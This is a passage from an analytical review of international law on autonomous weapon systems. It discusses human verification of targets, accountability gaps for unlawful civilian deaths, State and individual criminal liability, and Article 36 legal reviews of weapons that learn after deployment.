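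Here he disagrees with the ICRC, which maintains that people must make the legal determinations and cannot delegate them to machines. Sari describes its 2026 position as requiring users, when they activate the system, to assess every possible strike across the whole area and period of operation. He replies that if people had to complete verification themselves before launch, no AWS could be lawful, which the ICRC does not claim.

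The ICRC could reply that Article 57 requires only what is feasible. A commander who has chosen the category, area and level of certainty, with good reason to trust the system, may have done everything feasible without seeing the radar. The machine would then be applying her judgement. For the Harpy, this disagreement is largely about words. It matters more for Sari's other example, a weapon modelled on the Israeli SPICE-250 guided bomb, which he imagines searching for several kinds of vehicle and ranking those it finds. Such a system relies on learned features that are only proxies for the legally relevant ones, so human approval of the category gives less assurance that the object it hits is a lawful target.

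Sari thinks people must verify a target if they can feasibly do so more reliably than the machine, other things being equal. But he would let a capable system do all the verification where involving people would sacrifice too much military advantage for the protection it adds. This is the most contestable part of his argument, because an army can nearly always say that a person would slow it down. The CCW expert group's draft of June 2026 does not settle the matter. It calls for "assessment of legal obligations by a human", which Sari thinks could mean either that a person must make the assessment or only that a person must be responsible for it.

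His argument also makes the proportionality rule harder to meet for every AWS that finds its own targets. If the rule applies only once the system has chosen a specific target, the commander's estimate before launch cannot be enough. Sari sees three ways to comply: send the sensor data back to a person, have the machine assess proportionality, or program it to break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians or their property. Breaking off requires the least judgement from the machine, but it would rule out many attacks, and a Harpy would need more than a radar seeker to detect the risk.

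## Who answers for unlawful harm, and what a weapons review can prevent

Even a commander who takes every feasible precaution may launch an AWS that kills the wrong people. Suppose a naval officer sends one against enemy patrol boats in a strait and it sinks a fishing boat, killing six civilians. She chose the search area sensibly and followed the manual. The engineers had trained the recognition software years earlier on data that happened to include no boats of that type, and the officials who approved the weapon had tested it competently. A court cannot punish the weapon, and none of these people wanted or expected the deaths.

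### The accountability gap

Critics call this the accountability gap. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) is the best-known statement of the argument. It covers the criminal liability of operators and commanders, and the obstacles to suing for damages, such as the immunity of military manufacturers and loopholes in product liability law.

Ordinary criminal law can deal with an officer who uses an AWS to kill civilians on purpose, so the argument is most convincing where everyone has behaved well. Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) warns that such weapons may sink a cruise ship or shoot down an airliner "without any individual acting intentionally or recklessly". Crootof thinks nobody can or should be criminally liable in that case.

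In *Accountability*, the seventh chapter, McFarland (2020) rejects the suggestion that autonomy would create a gap that robs the law of its normative power, meaning its power to guide behaviour. This fits his view of AWS as machines, since people still hold the legal duties and can answer for breaking them. The claim he rejects is a strong one, since armies have always killed some civilians through honest mistakes that no court punished, and the law still guides soldiers. A few cases like the fishing boat would therefore not refute McFarland, but such cases would be a serious problem if AWS made them common.

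### What the State owes

The State is the easiest party to hold responsible. Under articles adopted in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, a State is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches its obligations. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I also makes a State responsible for all acts of its armed forces. McFarland finds that autonomy would not greatly affect how this law works. McDougall (2019) takes the same view in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability*, because a State's act can be wrongful without proof of intent.

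A State is responsible for a private weapons developer's conduct if the developer acts under the State's direction or control, according to *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). If the developer worked independently and the State failed to review the weapon properly, the State is responsible for that failure. A State may also be responsible if it supplies AWS to another State knowing that the recipient will use them for violations. Transfers of AWS already happen. Copeland's doctoral thesis, *The Article 36 legal review of weapons enhanced by AI (autonomous weapons)*, cites a 2021 UN report on Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones that Libyan government forces used against a rival army's convoys. According to the report, the drones could attack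 without a data link to an operator.

Pacholska's *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022) traces the real difficulty to an older uncertainty about how the law treats mistakes. In her example, an automated gun guards a military base near the front. Villagers flee towards the base at night, carrying machetes for protection, and do not react to warnings. The system marks them as a threat, sentries confirm that they look hostile, and the commander authorises fire. Some lawyers think any attack on civilians breaches the principle of distinction. Others think "directing" an attack at civilians implies some intent, so an honest and reasonable mistake is not a breach.

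Pacholska finds modest support for the second view in case law, including a 2005 award by the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission. If this view is right, the State whose weapon sank the fishing boat may have no legal duty to compensate the families, although States often make voluntary payments. She is right that AI did not cause this problem, but an army that relies on software to identify targets could make many more honest mistakes.

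McFarland thinks State responsibility is unlikely to restrain violations sufficiently, so he does not rely on it alone. Bo and colleagues give some reasons for this view. Usually an injured State has to bring the claim, and a neglected weapons review does not in itself injure another State. Governments also don't have to disclose their reviews, so outsiders may never learn that one was inadequate. When a claim succeeds, the treasury pays rather than the people who made the decisions.

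### The war crime of attacking civilians

McFarland examines individual liability through a case study of one war crime under the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC). The crime, defined in Article 8(2)(b)(i), is intentionally directing attacks against civilians who are not taking a direct part in hostilities.

The prosecutor must prove three material elements, which are facts about what happened: the accused directed an attack, its object was civilians, and it took place in the context of an international armed conflict. Launching an AWS seems enough to count as directing an attack, at least if the AWS is a machine that its operator uses. The second element is harder to apply to the fishing boat because the weapon aimed at civilians, but the officer had sent it against patrol boats. It is unclear whether the object of her attack was the civilians or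 the patrol boats.

The mental elements are a bigger obstacle. Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge. A person intends her conduct if she means to engage in it, and she intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In *Katanga* (2014), a case about an attack on a Congolese village, the ICC's judges took this awareness to mean "virtual certainty". McDougall explains that Article 30 excludes recklessness (consciously taking an unjustified risk), which the earlier tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda had accepted. The *Katanga* judges also classed making civilians the object of an attack as conduct. This suggests that the accused must have meant to attack civilians, and that foreseeing their deaths is not enough.

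The naval officer therefore has a good defence, because she meant to sink patrol boats. It is less clear whether an admiral who orders a long campaign has one. If the weapon attacks a civilian boat in 1% of launches, a single launch is very unlikely to kill civilians, but the chance of at least one such attack over 500 independent launches is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99%. An admiral who knows the error rate can be virtually certain that civilians will die, without knowing which launch will kill them.

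Even this does not look like an intent to attack civilians. It is closer to the separate war crime of wilful killing, for which it can be enough to know that deaths will follow in the ordinary course of events. But the accused must also know the facts that gave the victims their protected status, and a court would have to decide whether knowing a statistic about a campaign meets that requirement.

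McDougall describes cases in which a prosecutor would have a better chance. An operator who deliberately gives the weapon unlawful targeting parameters is likely to be guilty of both crimes. So is someone who keeps using a weapon after it becomes apparent that a programming error makes it attack indiscriminately. If an officer sends a weapon into a crowded area knowing that it cannot tell fighters from civilians, a prosecutor would have a good chance of convicting her at least of wilful killing. Unlike the officer in the strait, the person in each of these cases knew what the weapon would do.

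McFarland recommends some ways to accommodate AWS in the Rome Statute, separately from the lists in his last chapter. Other writers have focused on the mental element of crimes. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) criticises Article 30 as increasingly out of step with autonomous military operations. Accepting recklessness as sufficient for guilt would make it easier to hold commanders responsible when they knowingly take a risk on an unreliable weapon. It would not cover the naval officer, who behaved as a reasonable person might have done.

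Bo and colleagues point to two other omissions. International law has no agreed definition of a war crime of indiscriminate attack, and it does not make failing to take precautions a crime in itself. Indiscriminate attacks and failures to take precautions are closer to what usually goes wrong with an AWS than deliberate attacks on civilians are. But McDougall warns against using criminal law to fix IHL indirectly. She thinks States should first decide which weapons are acceptable, and can then amend criminal law if they want to close the gap.

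### Why developers are hard to reach

Developers now make some of the decisions that soldiers used to make, so prosecutors might try to hold developers responsible instead. McFarland and McCormack considered this possibility in their 2014 article.

One obstacle the article raises to holding developers responsible for war crimes is that these crimes need a connection to an armed conflict, and developers often finish their work before one begins. Peretko's *The Act of Killing* cites the article for the point that weapons developed in peacetime or in the lead-up to war fall outside the required period. The same rule may protect the people who procured them. The obstacle is weaker for software than for guns, because developers can update software during a war.

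A developer also rarely carries out the attack herself, so she is more likely to be charged with aiding and abetting. The prosecutor must connect her work to the crime and prove a guilty mind. Under Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute, she must have helped "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Earlier courts accepted knowledge of the crime as enough. In 1946 a British military court convicted two men whose company had supplied Zyklon B gas to concentration camps, because they knew that the SS was using it to murder people. An engineer whose software misidentifies a fishing boat has neither the purpose nor the knowledge. Aiding and abetting also requires a crime, so if the officer at sea committed none, the engineer may not be liable as an accomplice.

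*Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024) examines whether a programmer could instead be guilty as a direct perpetrator. She must have caused the harm, which depends on whether she could foresee the risk and whether dealing with it was part of her job. She might meet this test if she designed a recognition algorithm badly, but probably not if someone else mislabelled the training data. The chapter also describes a civilian precedent from 2018, when an Uber test car in autonomous mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found failings by both the safety driver and the company, but prosecutors charged only the driver.

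### Commanders and war torts

Command responsibility has a lower mental threshold, but it applies only when a human subordinate has committed a crime with the AWS. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a commander is liable for crimes by forces under her effective control if she knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Her forces must have committed a crime, which an AWS cannot do, and in McFarland's view an AWS is not a subordinate at all.

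The book also surveys remedies in tort law, which compensates people for wrongs, and in administrative law. Crootof proposes "war torts", under which a State would have to pay for serious violations of IHL even if no individual was at fault. This suits the fishing boat case better than a criminal trial, and it would give States a financial reason to buy reliable weapons. States would still have to accept the liability, though, and a payment does not express the same condemnation as a conviction. Pacholska's problem would also remain unless the scheme covered honest mistakes.

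### How much of the gap remains

McFarland is right that someone will normally be answerable for an AWS in some legal sense, but individual criminal liability is much less certain. Bo and colleagues accept that existing law can in theory hold both States and individuals responsible, but they find that violations are hard to trace to anyone in practice. States disagree about what IHL requires of people who use AWS. Investigators may also struggle to find where the failure occurred, because so many people contribute to an attack and the software can be opaque. But an AWS may keep digital logs, which could make an investigation easier than one that depends on soldiers' memories.

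Lawyers also disagree about whether a single commander must take responsibility for all the legal judgements in an attack or the whole chain of command shares it. GIGA, a German research institute, argues that no single commander can bear all the responsibility because it is spread across so many people. The CCW's expert group has agreed since 2018 that accountability cannot pass to machines, but it has not settled which humans should be accountable.

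The best defence of McFarland is probably that human warfare has the same accountability gap. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, concedes this but argues that no one should accept the gap as inevitable. It also questions the comparison, because armies use AWS together with soldiers and with AI systems that recommend targets. This reply is fair, because the fact that courts already fail to punish many wrongful deaths is a weak reason to adopt weapons that might add to them.

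### Reviewing a weapon before anyone uses it

McFarland describes weapons reviews as a prospective form of accountability. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a State that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". In the fishing boat case, a reviewer would have had to find the gap in the training data before the navy bought the weapon.

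The duty clearly binds the parties to the Protocol. Sanders and Copeland, in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argue that other States must also review new weapons, as part of a broader duty to use weapons lawfully. But McFarland and Zena Assaad wrote in a 2023 article that the duty to review weapons had not become customary law. They also noted that only a handful of States, including the United States, are known to conduct reviews.

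A traditional review has four parts, according to Sanders and Copeland. The reviewer first confirms that the object needs a review and identifies its normal use. The reviewer then checks it against bans on specific weapons, checks it against the general bans on unnecessary suffering and indiscriminate effects, and considers other law and policy, including the Martens Clause. The weapon is found lawful, unlawful, or lawful with restrictions. For a heavy machine gun this is enough, because the reviewer can assume that a trained soldier will fire it lawfully. If a computer fires the same gun, the reviewer also has to ask whether the computer will recognise civilians or surrendering soldiers.

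Testing can only partly establish how reliable a system is. To be 95% confident that it makes fewer than one error in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 independent trials without an error. Software that is reliable in one setting can fail in another, so the tester needs the same confidence for each setting. Covering 60 combinations of terrain, weather and jamming would take about 180,000 trials.

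Reviewers also need a standard to test against, and none exists for machines. Sanders and Copeland cite the *Galić* case, in which the Yugoslavia tribunal asked whether an attacker had a "reasonable belief" that a target was lawful. At least two States tell their soldiers to be reasonably certain. McFarland and Assaad ask whether standards written for human beliefs can apply to a machine, and whether machines should meet a higher one. Even with a clear standard, a reviewer would need to understand both targeting law and complex software, and few people do.

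A review can be useful without reaching certainty. In an example from Sanders and Copeland, a drone can identify a military objective to the required standard from 300 metres, but only from 30 metres in smoke or cloud. The reviewer would recommend restricting its use accordingly. The restriction would also help a prosecutor, because a commander who had read and ignored it could not say she did not know about the danger.

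### Weapons that learn after deployment

McFarland and Assaad's article is about weapons that keep learning in the field. Because one review before deployment may not be enough, many lawyers propose further reviews during such a weapon's service life. But Article 36 reviews are meant to prevent unlawful use, and if a reviewer looks at new behaviour only after the weapon has adopted it, the army may already have used an unreviewed weapon in combat.

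McFarland and Assaad accept repeated reviews provided each one covers the weapon's present behaviour and whatever it might reasonably learn before the next. Engineers would probably have to limit what the weapon can learn between reviews. A weapon could learn to aim ahead of a moving target without needing a new review, because its goal is the same and the legal risk has not increased. It would need a new review if it learned to fire closer to civilians than the original review had assumed.

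The distinction is sensible, but it is hard to apply to a system whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. A weapon that becomes better at hitting moving vehicles might also fire more often at ambulances. Stating a fixed limit, such as a minimum distance from civilians, is easier than forecasting everything the weapon may learn, but the limit works only if the weapon can detect civilians. McFarland and Assaad also recognise that each weapon in a large force may learn something different, and that reviewers may be unable to reach any of them during the fighting.

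Copeland's thesis would add a "functional review" to the weapons review, because the traditional method does not examine targeting law in detail. This review would cover the targeting rules that each autonomous function engages. For the weapon in the strait, reviewers would have to ask how it verifies that a vessel is a patrol boat, as well as whether its warhead is lawful. Copeland also extends the process over the weapon's whole life, in three stages. In the informative stage, lawyers tell designers what the law requires. In the determinative stage, reviewers decide whether the weapon is lawful before anyone uses it in war. The governance stage covers monitoring afterwards.

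This is a smaller departure from McFarland than it may seem. McFarland and Assaad also accept that reviewers must consider targeting law when a machine performs targeting functions, and Copeland works from the existing Article 36 duty. The clearer disagreement is about when a review is necessary. McFarland and Assaad think a weapon that only improves within reviewed limits does not strictly need another review. Sanders and Copeland call for continuing legal review of any changes a learning weapon makes to how it operates. Their approach demands more of an army with thousands of learning drones, but it does not depend on the first reviewer correctly predicting what the drones would learn.
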